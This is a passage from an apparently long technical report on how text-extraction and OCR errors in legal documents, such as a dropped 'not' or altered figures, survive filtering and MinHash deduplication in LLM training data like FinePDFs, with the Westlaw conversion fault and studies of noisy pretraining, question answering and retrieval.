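| Subsection (3) | The right to choose email, and section 2 | People without lawyers can receive notice only by certified mail |
| Subsection (1) | Every new delivery rule, and section 2 | The repealed law appears as the amended version |

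The last row combines two errors. Without the strikethrough, subsection (1) contains the old section word for word. If the text after it is also missing, the extracted text introduces an amendment but gives only the law that the amendment replaced, with no second set of delivery methods to make a reader suspicious.

A passage missing from a definition can change the meaning of every section that uses the term, including sections that survived intact. In the 2017 Idaho bill, the new definition of "contested case" runs over a page break, and the next sentence excludes proceedings by the public utilities commission, the industrial commission and certain other agencies. If a file stopped before that sentence, the definition would seem to cover those agencies' proceedings.

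Notes outside the main text can also go missing from complete files. Zhao and colleagues also ran a Microsoft benchmark for Word files, which includes eight questions about footnotes. Plain-text extraction, Docling and two other common converters all scored zero on those questions. The team's own parser did too, until the team used the benchmark to find and fix the fault. If a policy put an exception in a footnote, these tools would have extracted the rule without the exception.

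### The Westlaw fault

A conversion error at Thomson Reuters damaged published court decisions for more than a year before the company found it. Thomson Reuters runs the Westlaw database and publishes the printed volumes that American lawyers cite for most federal decisions. Courts supply many of those decisions as PDFs. In November 2014 the company upgraded the software that converts the PDFs, and the new version dropped small pieces of text.

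The company became aware of the problem in March 2016 and wrote to customers in April. According to the letter, reproduced in CRIV Connection's *Thomson Reuters Announcement of Case Errors on Westlaw and in Reporters* (2016), the problem affected about 0.5% of the decisions added during the period. A post on Dewey B Strategic, a legal information blog, gives the figure as .05% in one place, but this is evidently a slip, because the post also gives it as "one-half of 1%" and reprints the letter.

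Dewey B Strategic breaks the total down into 480 reported federal cases, 110 state cases and about 1,500 unreported federal cases. It adds that some text was out of order as well as missing. Citeblog counted more than 2,500 cases on the company's list a week after the announcement. The corrected decisions, in Thomson Reuters' *Decisions with National Reporter System Citation*, include *ACLU v. Clapper*, on the government's bulk collection of telephone records, and *DeBoer v. Snyder*, on same-sex marriage.

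All the missing words were near page breaks, according to Citeblog. A publisher has to remove the page divisions from a court's PDF and rejoin the paragraphs and footnotes that run across them, and the software evidently failed at this step. The list included no decisions from the California or New York courts. California also releases its opinions as Word files and New York uses HTML, so the publisher did not have to reassemble PDF pages.

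Thomson Reuters told customers that none of the errors had changed the meaning of the law. Citeblog's examination partly supports this. The great majority of the omissions made a sentence unintelligible, and a lawyer who can't understand a sentence will usually look for another copy. In the Illinois murder case *People v. Smith*, Westlaw's description of the charges included the words "three-count indictment lawful justification and with intent". The missing words almost certainly included "without", because Illinois defines murder as killing without lawful justification. Enough other words were missing for a reader to notice the error.

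Other omissions left no trace in the text. Some decisions lost a closing "So ordered" or the word "Plaintiff" before a name, which a reader could discover only by comparing the Westlaw version with the court's original word for word. Those losses were harmless, but a missing exception at the end of a sentence would have been equally hard to see, and the only assurance that no exceptions were lost comes from Thomson Reuters' own review. Ambrogi (2016), a lawyer and legal journalist, noted that the company hadn't explained whether its own checks or an outsider had found the fault.

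Citeblog also found the errors in Google Scholar, Fastcase and Ravel Law, which apparently took their text from Thomson Reuters' published version. Lexis, Bloomberg Law and Casemaker included the words missing from that version. Lexis worked from the courts' own files and took only the page numbers from the printed volumes.

Thomson Reuters corrected Westlaw and reprinted the affected books. The Kathrine R. Everett Law Library's *Glitch Left Out Words from 600 Cases Since 2014* (2016) reports that this university library alone had to replace 104 volumes. Anyone who had already copied or scanned the faulty version would have had to find out about the corrections and repeat the work.

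## What filtering and duplicate removal do to these errors

Before training on extracted text, developers usually strip repeated headers, drop documents that look worthless and delete duplicates. These steps remove a lot of visible damage, but they can't detect most silent errors, and duplicate removal can delete the correct copy of a rule.

Suppose a scanned ordinance says "The officer shall not disclose the record" and extraction drops the "not". In FinePDFs, the text would go through the steps below. The document counts come from Hugging Face, but the effects are inferences from how each step works.

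| Step | English documents left | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning of headers, page numbers and tables | not counted by language | None |
| Language check | 582.7 million | None |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 363.7 million | Can reduce many correct copies to one |
| Spam filter | 313.4 million | None |
| Removal of near-duplicates | 206.9 million | May keep either the correct or the wrong copy |

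Hugging Face tested many of its choices by training 1.67-billion-parameter models on 36 billion tokens of each version of the data and comparing their benchmark scores. The benchmarks cover reading, general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and tables, so a few rules reversed by extraction errors would hardly affect the scores.

### Headers, page numbers and tables

Hugging Face finds running headers and footers by comparing the lines at the top and bottom of each page, treating all digits as the same, and marking the longest pattern that recurs on enough pages. Removing these lines can repair a rule that runs over a page break, for example when a gazette's title separates "The officer shall not" from "disclose the record".

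The same method could delete part of a rule. It treats all digits as the same, so "Maximum fine: 200 pounds" and "Maximum fine: 500 pounds" would look like one repeated footer if they appeared at the bottom of different pages. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found this kind of loss when they used a similar method on the Harvard books. In a history of an Austrian military academy, many footnotes cite the war archive in almost the same words, and cleaning reduced these citations from 137 to 64.

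Their rule for page numbers removes any line of up to eight characters near the top or bottom of a page if it contains a digit and at most one non-digit character, not counting spaces. "§ 14" matches, so a section number on its own line could disappear. In a book of multiplication tables, where OCR had put each cell on a separate line, the rule removed an average of 8.7 lines per page as page numbers. A printed table of fines could lose figures in the same way. FinePDFs is probably safer here, at least for files that went through Docling, because Hugging Face tried to preserve genuine standalone numbers.

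FinePDFs also kept most of its tables, but when the layout model labelled an area as a picture, Hugging Face discarded the area's text unless more than 80% of the characters were letters. Only 44% of the characters in the traffic limits "Car 30 60 Lorry 50" are letters, so this rule would remove them if the layout model mistook their table for a picture.

Filters that drop lines with too few alphabetic words can also remove many numbers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of Polish print from 1800 to 1918. Its cleaning program dropped lines of four or more words when fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. In the scanned part of the corpus, this removed 9.9% of the lines but 52% of the digits. A time limit in an ordinary sentence would usually survive this filter, but one in a table or a list of fees might not.

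### The language check

Hugging Face runs a language detector on each page and averages the results. A missing "not" doesn't change the result, but bilingual laws can be hard to classify. The list of page languages for the 1975 South West African gazette in the FinePDFs preview has two Afrikaans entries, two English and four unknown. The page average put the gazette in the English collection with a score of 0.498, but a check of the whole text identified it as Afrikaans with a score of 0.957.

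Hugging Face advises anyone who wants text in one language to keep only documents with more than half their pages in that language. The gazette would fail this test for English, so the filter would remove its English rules along with the Afrikaans ones. Kocur set a limit on Cyrillic letters to reject bilingual gazettes from the period of Russian rule, which were the dirtiest part of the collection. A language filter may therefore remove a larger share of law than of other text when a country publishes its laws in two languages.

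### Exact duplicates

The next step deletes documents whose extracted text is identical to that of another document. In FinePDFs, this removed 38% of the English documents.

*RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset from the German academic web, had 84.9 million PDF captures but only 15.0 million different files. After OCR, 18% of the usable texts from these different files were still identical to another text.

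The ordinance without "not" has no exact match among the correct copies, so it stays in the data after duplicate removal. Suppose 20 websites have identical correct copies and one has the faulty scan. About 95% of the copies are right before duplicates are removed. Afterwards, one correct copy and one wrong copy remain.

Duplicate removal can also reduce the share of faulty copies. If 20 sites had copied the faulty text and only one had the correct version, it would remove 19 of the faulty copies. FinePDFs records a duplicate count for each document, so a developer could take the original numbers into account, but couldn't work them out from the text alone.

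### Quality scores

Hugging Face wrote four scoring guides and had a large language model, Qwen3-235B, use each one to rate about 300,000 samples. The team then trained small classifiers to predict those ratings. The classifiers' input is the first 2,048 tokens of a document, plus the last 2,048 if it is long, and does not include the page image.

One guide is specifically about extraction quality:

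| Score | Extracted text |
|---|---|
| 0 | Contains any garbage characters, even if 90% of it is perfectly readable |
| 1 | No garbage, but clear formatting problems such as malformed tables |
| 2 | Minor problems such as extra spaces inside words |
| 3 | Clean and easy to read |

The ordinance missing the word "not" would score 3 if the rest of its text were clean, but a statute with a few harmless errors like "marriage§" would probably score 0.

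Hugging Face tested several possible filters. The gazette's published scores show how each would treat one scanned law:

| Filter tested | Data removed | Gazette's score | Would the gazette pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction score of at least 1 (spam filter) | 13.8% | 1.81 | yes |
| Extraction score of at least 2.5 | 64.2% | 1.30 | no |
| Second education score of at least 3.5 | 80.3% | 1.48 | no |
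| Instruction score of at least 3.5 | 87.7% | 1.81 | no |
| Education score of at least 1.5 | 93.5% | 0.95 | no |

Models trained on text with an extraction score of at least 2.5 did slightly better than models trained on unfiltered text, but Hugging Face called the two nearly indistinguishable. This is a good reason not to discard almost two-thirds of a collection to remove visible damage, at least for a general-purpose model.

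The filter's failure to improve benchmark scores isn't evidence that extraction errors are harmless. The filter selects for tidy text, so the filtered and unfiltered collections may well have contained similar proportions of silent errors. It also changes the mix of documents, and the loss of useful ones with awkward tables or formulas could have offset any benefit from cleaner text. Even if the filter had removed every rule whose meaning had been reversed, these benchmarks probably wouldn't have measured the improvement.

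Hugging Face applied only the spam filter to the main FinePDFs collection, and only to English documents. The filter was meant to catch "bait" PDFs, which imitate a book or document that people search for but contain mostly keywords. Its scoring guide gives 2 points to coherent administrative documents, so most statutes should pass easily. Simple lists, schedules and unexplained data tables get 1 point, which is at the cutoff, so a separate schedule of limits is more likely to be removed than the law it belongs to.

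### Do quality filters remove more law than other text?

Educational filters probably do, but no published study appears to have measured how much legal text they remove.

The scoring guide for Hugging Face's smaller collection, FinePDFs-Edu, is based on how useful a text would be for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels". Texts too complex for those pupils get lower scores, so a tax statute would score badly even if it were extracted accurately, while a simple explanation of the same tax could score well. FinePDFs-Edu keeps only the top 10% of documents in each language, and the gazette, which scored 0.95 out of 5, probably isn't among them.

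Other developers use similar scores. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose developers filtered the training data in the later phases by a primary and grade-school education score, keeping the top 50% of the text in one phase and the top 35% in the next.

These classifiers also respond to style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in Wikipedia's style can raise its score enough to pass a filter. If that holds for law, a filter could keep an encyclopedia-style summary of a statute and remove the statute itself. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that one classifier had learned to favour shorter texts, because the good examples it was trained on were shorter than the bad ones. A classifier with that bias would give lower scores to long statutes.

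Some collections avoid the problem. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text in which a text-quality classifier was applied only to web pages, with an extremely low threshold.

It should be fairly easy to measure how much legal text filtering removes. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) labels documents by topic and compares the mix of topics before and after an educational filter. Adding a category for statutes and regulations to that comparison would measure this directly.

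Perplexity filters use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, and usually discard the least predictable documents. Lowry-Duda and colleagues calculated a closely related score, bits per byte, for almost all of the 1.39 billion paragraphs in the Harvard collection. This is the number of bits a small language model needs to encode each byte of text, so a lower score means more predictable text. They warn that the score measures predictability rather than value, and that legitimate but unusual material gets a high score. The many stock phrases in statutes should lower their scores, but archaic spelling and tables of figures would raise them.

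A bits-per-byte score like this is almost useless for finding a lost "not". Even if losing the word made the next one a thousand times less probable, that would add only about 10 bits, or 0.02 bits per byte in a paragraph of the collection's median length, 435 characters. The middle half of all paragraphs ranges from 1.18 to 2.03 bits per byte, so such a small change wouldn't stand out. If a transcription model replaced an unusual rule with a common one, the score would probably improve.

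Lowry-Duda and colleagues labeled paragraphs with the scores but didn't remove any because of them. Their edition leaves out one of the 983,004 volumes, a Dutch digest of court decisions printed as one enormous table that OCR had read badly.

### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Most large pipelines find near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. It begins by turning each document into a set of short overlapping sequences. With five-word sequences, "The officer shall not disclose the record" becomes:

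- The officer shall not disclose
- officer shall not disclose the
- shall not disclose the record

The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share, divided by the number of different sequences in both together. This is the Jaccard similarity, J, which *Wiki Dumps to Training Corpora* (2026) writes as

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for documents with nothing in common to 1 for documents with the same sequences.

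Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates J from a short signature. A hash function gives each sequence an effectively random number, and the software records the lowest number in each document. Every sequence in the two documents combined is equally likely to have the lowest number. The documents record the same lowest number only if they share the sequence that has it, so the probability of a match is J.

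The software repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into b groups of r numbers each. Two documents become a candidate pair if all the numbers in at least one group agree. One group agrees completely with probability J^r, and all b groups fail with probability (1 − J^r)^b. The probability of a match is therefore

1 − (1 − J^r)^b

FinePDFs uses 32 groups of 10 numbers, up from 14 groups of 8 in Hugging Face's earlier web dataset. Hugging Face increased both figures because PDFs are longer, but didn't fully test the new settings. With these settings, a pair of documents has a 50% chance of matching when J is about 0.68.

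Hugging Face's account doesn't give the length of the sequences. The calculations below assume five words, which is the length Kocur used.

### Two copies that differ by one "not"

Take a correct ordinance of 1,000 words and a copy that is identical except for one missing "not". The correct version has 996 sequences and the faulty one has 995. Five sequences in the correct version contain the "not", and four in the faulty version run across the gap where it should be. The other 991 are the same in both, provided no sequence repeats, so

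J = 991 / (991 + 5 + 4) = 0.991

The chance that any one group agrees is 0.991¹⁰, or about 0.91. The chance that none of the 32 groups agrees is about 1 in 10³⁴, so the software will treat the two ordinances as duplicates and delete one of them.

Shorter texts match almost as reliably as a complete law. At 100 words, J is still 0.91 and a match is practically certain despite the error. But the seven-word sentence about the officer shares no five-word sequence with the version that lacks "not", so J is 0 and the method treats the two as different texts.

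Near-duplicate removal treats an amendment the same way as an extraction error. If a legislature changes one time limit in this ordinance from 14 days to 30, the old and new versions have a J of 0.990. Near-duplicate removal will keep only one of them, and it could be the version no longer in force.

Chains of matches make this more likely. NVIDIA's *Fuzzy Duplicate Removal* describes a widely available tool that groups documents linked by matches and keeps one document from each group. If the 1990 version of a law matches the 1995 version, and the 1995 version matches the 2000 version, all three end up in the same group even if the first and last are quite different.

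### Independent scans of the same law

Now suppose two libraries scan the same printed law separately, and OCR gets 5% of the words wrong in each scan. If the errors are independent and evenly spread, a five-word sequence is correct in both scans with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. This gives

J = 0.60 / (2 − 0.60) = 0.43

The chance of a match is 0.6%, so both scans almost always stay in the collection. The result depends heavily on the error rate:

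| Words wrong in each scan | J | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.83 | 99% |
| 2% | 0.69 | 55% |
| 3% | 0.58 | 14% |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.6% |

In the North Carolina session laws, OCR got about 16% of the words wrong. Two independent scans of that quality would almost never match. But real errors tend to cluster, and two scans may share a misreading, such as "fhall" for "shall". Both effects would make the scans more similar than the table suggests.

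Measurements on real documents support this point. For *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*, Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues (2022) collected American newspaper articles from 1920 to 1977 and had people identify which ones came from the same original story. The average Jaccard similarity (J) between matching articles, based on their five-word sequences, was only 0.23. OCR errors were only one cause, since local papers also shortened and edited the stories. Hashing scored 73.7 at grouping articles by original story, where 100 is perfect, and a neural network that compares whole articles scored 91.5.

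Kocur found few near-duplicates in the Polish corpus, and removing them cut its size by 0.225%. Kocur calls this figure a lower bound, partly because a clean transcription and an OCR scan in the original spelling share too few sequences to match. Different extraction tools can create similar pairs from a single PDF. *LSHBloom* (2024) describes test data for duplicate removal that includes scientific papers extracted with three different tools.

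Keeping both scans of a law can help because one may preserve a "not" that the other has lost, and comparing them could expose the error. But near-duplicate removal can shift a collection towards bad scans, because errors make a scan less likely to match other copies and be removed. An error-free copy and a scan with 5% of its words wrong have a Jaccard similarity of 0.63 and a 28% chance of being matched as duplicates.

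Suppose a law is available as ten identical clean copies and five independent scans of that quality. Removing exact duplicates leaves one clean copy and all five scans. On average, one or two of the scans then match the clean copy as near-duplicates. If the software keeps one document from that group at random, the clean copy survives about 52% of the time. The unmatched scans all stay. The share of clean documents therefore falls from two-thirds to about one in nine on average.

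### Which copy survives

*Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a Portuguese web dataset, says that Datatrove, the software library Hugging Face used for FinePDFs, selects the surviving document at random by default. If Hugging Face kept that default, the first step would reduce the ordinance's 20 correct copies to one, and the second would choose at random between that copy and the faulty one. The faulty copy would then have an even chance of surviving.

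The Portuguese pipeline also gives each surviving document a weight based on the size of its group, up to a limit, so that developers can repeat widely copied texts during training. If the surviving copy were the ordinance without "not", the correct copies that were removed would add to its weight, and the model could be trained on the wrong rule more often.

*Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) instead keeps the first document in a fixed processing order. This makes the result reproducible, but the order is unrelated to accuracy.

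Kocur kept the longest copy. This rule would keep the correct version of the ordinance, which is four characters longer because it includes "not". But it would keep the wrong version of an amending bill if one copy correctly left out the struck-through sentences and another included them as ordinary text. It also tends to select copies with stray headers and OCR debris.

Choosing by source is more promising. *K2-V2* (2025) prioritizes documents from curated collections over those from Common Crawl, and newer documents over older ones. This rule would probably favor an official database of laws over a random website. However, some curated collections consist of old OCR text, and a recently collected file may contain a law repealed decades ago.

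*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks possible duplicates before deleting any. MinHash finds candidate pairs, and a second program counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. This should prevent some false matches, but two 1,000-word ordinances that differ by a single word would almost certainly still count as duplicates. The pipeline then chooses which copy to keep by source priority, document quality and a fixed tie-break. A quality score would help it choose a clean copy over a garbled scan, but not a correct ordinance over an equally fluent copy that is missing the word "not".

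Duplicates can be labeled instead of deleted. Lowry-Duda and colleagues found 51 million groups of near-identical paragraphs in the Harvard books and left them all in place with labels, except for library notices about overdue fines. Anyone using the collection can still remove the extra copies, or check whether the paragraphs in a group differ by a "not" or a number.

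## How noisy text affects a model's general performance

Filtering leaves both visible and silent errors in the training text. Several teams have trained language models on damaged text and measured the effect, but nearly all the damage they studied was visible. Small amounts of random gibberish barely affect a model's general abilities, while heavy OCR damage greatly slows learning. None of these experiments tested whether a model learned a reversed rule.

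### Models trained on raw and corrected OCR

In *An Assessment of the Impact of OCR Noise on Language Models*, Todorov and Colavizza (2022) made an early direct comparison between language models trained on raw OCR and models trained on human-checked text of the same historical documents. For each kind of model, they trained one copy from scratch on each version and compared what the two copies had learned.

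These models represent each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses get similar lists. For every word, Todorov and Colavizza found the k most similar words in each copy and calculated the share that the two copies had in common:

overlap = (neighbours in both copies) / k

If k is 10 and five neighbours are the same, the overlap is 0.5.

| Language | Characters of text | Average CER | Average WER |
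|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.7 million | 28.6% | 53.6% |
| English | 6.6 million | 7.5% | 14.6% |
| French | 10.6 million | 6.4% | 19.3% |
| German | 15.9 million | 24.0% | 81.3% |

The losses were large where the OCR was poor. In French, the best models had an overlap above 80% when the lists being compared each held 5% of the vocabulary. In German, the overlap reached 80% only when each list held about 55% of the vocabulary, and even two random lists of that size would share about 55% of their words.

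BERT and ALBERT, which use the same transformer design as today's language models, were usually less resilient than simpler methods that learn from which words occur near each other. The exception was German, which had the largest corpus and where BERT and ALBERT did best.

BERT's apparent weakness may be partly due to instability. It has 108 million parameters (adjustable internal numbers), far too many for 6.6 million characters of English, so two copies trained on the same text might also disagree. Todorov and Colavizza averaged three runs but didn't report how much such copies disagreed. The simplest method they tested only counts words, so it would give identical results each time it was trained on the same text. They also removed all digits before training the simpler models, so those results don't show the effect of misread time limits.

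### Random tokens in pretraining

Later experiments came closer to modern pretraining. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained models with GPT-2's design and size (124 million parameters) on 8 billion tokens of web data. They mixed in sequences of random tokens that made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data.

The main measure was the loss on clean text. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, so a lower average loss means better predictions. With 5% noise the loss rose by only 0.2%, and with 20% noise by about 1%. On scientific papers and Wikipedia articles, the models trained with noise did slightly better than the model trained without noise.

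Ru and colleagues also tested the models on four text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 71.2% for the clean model and between 71.1% and 71.3% at all three noise levels. Noise drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary lowered accuracy to 69.8%, even though it had raised the loss less than ordinary random tokens did. Loss is therefore an imperfect guide to task performance. But the drop appeared only with the simpler of two classifiers, so it is weak evidence that this noise does lasting harm.

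In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (May 2026), Guo, Peng and colleagues trained models with up to a billion parameters. They replaced a share of the training sequences with random tokens and gave the models two standard tests. In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, and lower perplexity means better predictions. In PIQA, it chooses the more sensible of two ways to do a physical task, so guessing gets 50%.

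| Model | Random sequences | LAMBADA perplexity | PIQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 0% | 405 | 60.5% |
| 160 million parameters | 10% | 405 | 59.9% |
| 160 million parameters | 30% | 489 | 59.6% |
| 160 million parameters | 50% | 797 | 58.5% |
| 1 billion parameters | 0% | 114 | 62.7% |
| 1 billion parameters | 5% | 130 | 62.6% |
| 1 billion parameters | 10% | 142 | 61.7% |
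| 1 billion parameters | 15% | 160 | 61.6% |

For the smaller model, loss on clean text rose from 3.627 without noise to 3.818 when half the sequences were random. Most of this increase seems to come from the model seeing less real text, because noise took its place. When Guo and colleagues doubled the length of training, the half-random run saw as much real text as the original clean run, and its loss fell to 3.656. The remaining gap of 0.029 is about 15% of the original increase.

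They also made models more tolerant of noise by training them briefly, before pretraining, on artificial sequences that look random but contain hidden patterns. With 15% noise, a billion-parameter model prepared this way needed 49% fewer tokens of ordinary training data to match the final loss of an unprepared one.

The preparation seems to work by changing how models treat corrupted tokens. Unprepared models increasingly used corrupted tokens to predict other corrupted tokens, and prepared models did this less. The method probably wouldn't help with a fluent error such as "80 years" for "30 years", because nothing around it is corrupted.

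### Damage from real OCR

Real OCR errors can harm a model's performance much more than these figures suggest. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, the model of pre-1931 English that uses some of the Harvard books. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, patents, case law and other texts.

In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional OCR output learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, averaged over 63 tests and with the same amount of computing. Cleaning up typical OCR artifacts with simple rules raised this to about 70%.

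This seems hard to reconcile with a 1% rise in loss from 20% random noise, but there are two likely reasons for the difference. First, small differences in loss can represent a lot of training. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, doubling the smaller model's training on clean text reduced its loss by only 3.3%. Second, random sequences leave the rest of the text intact, whereas bad OCR can damage almost every sentence. Errors such as "everytliinff is ere", from the team's sample of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, make both the words and their context harder to learn from.

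Other scanned collections are cleaner. Kocur checked every word of the Polish corpus for four signs of damage, such as a digit attached to a letter or a word of four or more letters without a vowel. The checks flagged 1.83% of the words in the scanned part and 0.26% in a clean transcribed collection, where almost all the hits must be false alarms. Subtracting the second rate from the first, Kocur estimates that 1.57% of the scanned words, about 49 million, are corrupted. In English, all four checks would miss errors such as "now" for "not" and "fhall" for "shall".

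Newer transcription software may not solve the problem for talkie, a model meant to contain no information from after 1930. Levine and colleagues found that VLM-based systems were more accurate but tended to insert modern facts into old texts. For a model like talkie, such insertions can be worse than garbled words because they add the information it is meant to exclude. The team is building its own OCR system for old print.

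### Choosing an extraction tool by training on its output

To choose the extraction software for FinePDFs, Hugging Face ran seven tools on the same documents, trained a small model on each tool's output, and compared the models' benchmark scores. It used the same method to test filters.

Docling consistently ranked first. PyMuPDF4LLM came close and was almost eight times faster, so the team recommends it to anyone with limited computing power. The other tools compared were PyMuPDF, PyPDFium2, PyPDF, Extractous and PDFMiner.

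The comparison shows that the choice of tool matters, but the published ranking doesn't show how much. Hugging Face ranked the models on each group of tasks and averaged the ranks, so a tool that wins every task by a tiny margin gets the same average rank as one that wins by a large margin.

The ranking probably also reflects differences in layout more than in spelling. These tools mostly extract the same stored characters, including any errors, and differ more in how they handle columns, headings and tables.

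Extracted PDFs are useful for training despite their errors. Hugging Face found that mixing FinePDFs with two filtered web datasets gave better scores than Nemotron-CC v2, a leading web dataset. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a strict filter for extraction quality barely changed benchmark scores.

### Why these results don't settle the question about rules

Random noise is visible, and a model can learn to treat it separately. To explain why noise did so little harm, Ru and colleagues describe the training data as a mixture:

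training data = α × noise + (1 − α) × clean text

Here α is the share of noise. The mathematical argument assumes that no sequence can occur in both the noise and the normal text. This is reasonable for random tokens, because a string of gibberish almost never begins an ordinary sentence. Learning which words follow gibberish therefore has little effect on the model's predictions for normal text.

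A silent error breaks this assumption. The correct sentence and the copy that has lost its "not" both begin with "The officer shall", so nothing in those words signals to the model that one version is damaged. Training on the damaged copy therefore directly affects the model's prediction for the correct one.

Silent errors also don't average out in the same way. Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of "The officer shall not disclose the record", and 20 of them have an error at "not". Here is what an idealised model would predict after "The officer shall" if it learned the exact proportions:

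| Error in the 20 damaged copies | Probability of "not" | Most likely alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 20 different non-words, such as "n0t" and "nct" | 80% | any one of the non-words, at 1% each |
| "not" is missing every time | 80% | "disclose", at 20% |

In the first case the errors are scattered, so no single wrong version appears often enough to rival the correct one, while in the second they all support the opposite rule. If the training set contains only a damaged copy, no other copy can offset its errors. Many old ordinances probably have very few copies online, and removing duplicates can reduce the number further.

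A real model may have seen thousands of similar confidentiality rules that contain "not", and these could outweigh one bad copy. This would help less with an unusual rule, which has fewer similar rules to support it.

Average loss, like a paragraph's bits-per-byte score, is too coarse to reveal such an error. Suppose learning a wrong rule makes one token in a million-token test set a thousand times less probable. The average loss rises by ln(1,000) / 1,000,000, or about 0.000007. In the experiments by Guo and colleagues, the loss varied by about 0.001 between clean runs that differed only in their random seeds. Raising the loss by that much would take roughly 145 such errors per million tokens.

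Standard benchmarks don't help either, because they don't test knowledge of what particular laws say. MMLU-Redux, one of the benchmarks Hugging Face used, includes some law questions, but they cover general legal principles.

Good benchmark results after training on noisy text therefore don't show whether the model learned its rules correctly. Experiments that plant single false statements in training data are more informative. Benchmarks also affect what developers fix. A team that judges its data by benchmark scores has good reason to clean up heavy OCR damage but almost none to look for a missing "not".

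### Answering questions from damaged text

Researchers have done more work on what happens when a trained model reads damaged text in its prompt. This work is evidence about using a model rather than training one, because text in a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters.

Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, built a set of about 60,000 questions and answers from historical documents in three languages. They asked six open models each question twice, once with a corrected passage and once with the raw OCR text. The table shows the relative fall in two scores when the models received the raw text. The first is the share of responses that contained the correct answer word for word. The second, BERTScore, measures how similar in meaning a response is to the correct answer.

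| Language | Average CER of the raw text | Fall in responses containing the answer | Fall in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.9% | 8–15% | 2–5% |
| French | 5.2% | 19–22% | 1–2% |
| German | 28.2% | 59–66% | 4–9% |

The difference between the two scores suggests that part of the fall is due only to spelling. In one German example, the raw text has "Bürgermeistet" for "Bürgermeister" (mayor), and the model copies the misspelling into its answer. A reader would understand the answer, but it fails a strict comparison.

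For rules, a more lenient measure like BERTScore can understate serious errors. It would presumably rate an answer of "80 years" as very similar to "30 years", even though the difference could decide a case.

The languages aren't strictly comparable. The share of responses containing the answer fell more in French than in English, even though French had the lowest error rate. This may be because French answers averaged 3.1 words, against 2.1 in English, which gives errors more chances to prevent a match. GPT-3.5, not people, produced most of the "corrected" English passages. The German figures are the least reliable, because the supposedly corrected text still contained many errors, and even with that text no model included the answer in more than 18% of its responses.

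Piryani and colleagues also had a model, Gemma-2 27B, correct the raw text before answering. They used 513 English questions for which people had prepared an accurate text. Exactly correct answers rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, compared with 16.8% for the accurate text. But the share of responses containing the correct answer fell from 46.2% to 43.1%, so the correction seems to have removed some right answers while repairing others.

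Raw OCR can also make text less useful than the page image. In *Detecting Latin in Historical Books with Large Language Models* (2025), text-only models scored over 14 points lower on raw OCR of 18th-century books than on a version that OpenAI's o1 had corrected. On the raw text, they scored lower than the best model given only the page images.

### Searching damaged documents

Many legal and office tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. An extraction error can make the search miss the right passage or make the model misinterpret a passage it receives.

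Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured both effects in *OCR Hinders RAG*, using 8,498 questions about 1,261 PDFs from seven fields, including law. They removed questions that a model could answer from memory, so their benchmark, unlike most, tests what a particular document says.

With human-checked text, the complete system had an average F1 score of 36.1 out of 100. With the best automatic transcription, produced by the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the score fell to 31.1, a relative loss of 14%. The score was low even with human-checked text, so many of the mistakes were not caused by OCR.

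The team then added two kinds of noise to the text. Formatting noise, such as extra commands for bold type or a different way of writing tables, had a modest effect, mainly on questions about tables, formulas and charts. Semantic noise consisted of recognition errors that change the content. At its most severe, it reduced the performance of most search methods and models by nearly half.

Error counts predicted these results poorly. Of two extraction tools, MinerU made fewer character errors than Marker, but searches of Marker's text found more of the relevant content, scoring 56.6 compared with 50.1 for MinerU's.

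Some questions required the system to join text across columns or page breaks, as a reader must do when a rule's exception is on the next page. On these questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 8.8, compared with 17.8 for MinerU and 18.7 for the human-checked text. Hugging Face considers VLMs best at reading order, but Zhang and colleagues found that they often failed to merge split paragraphs. Both could be right if VLMs follow columns well within a page but don't rejoin paragraphs that are interrupted.

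### Contracts with altered figures

*The Legal OCR Trust Gap* (Mahfouz, 2026), an audit of commercial contracts, comes closest to testing errors that reverse a rule. Mahfouz gave two VLMs images of contracts and asked 217 questions about them. The models answered with the image alone, with the image and a clean OCR transcript, and with the image and a transcript containing three-character edits to numerical clauses. The table shows how much each transcript raised the share of responses that contained the correct answer.

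| Model | Gain from clean transcript | Gain from edited transcript | Difference in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.60 points | 10.14 points | 1 of 217 |
| InternVL3-8B | 30.41 points | 29.49 points | 2 of 217 |

The edited transcripts helped almost exactly as much as the clean ones. Mahfouz concludes that the models treated the altered text as authoritative, but the equal scores alone don't establish this. A model that copied a wrong figure would miss any question that asked for it. Since the scores hardly fell, either few questions depended on an edited figure or the models often took the right one from the image.

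The result does show that altered clauses may not show up in a total score. A company comparing the two transcripts with this test would find that their scores differed by one or two questions, and might reasonably conclude that the transcripts were equally good.

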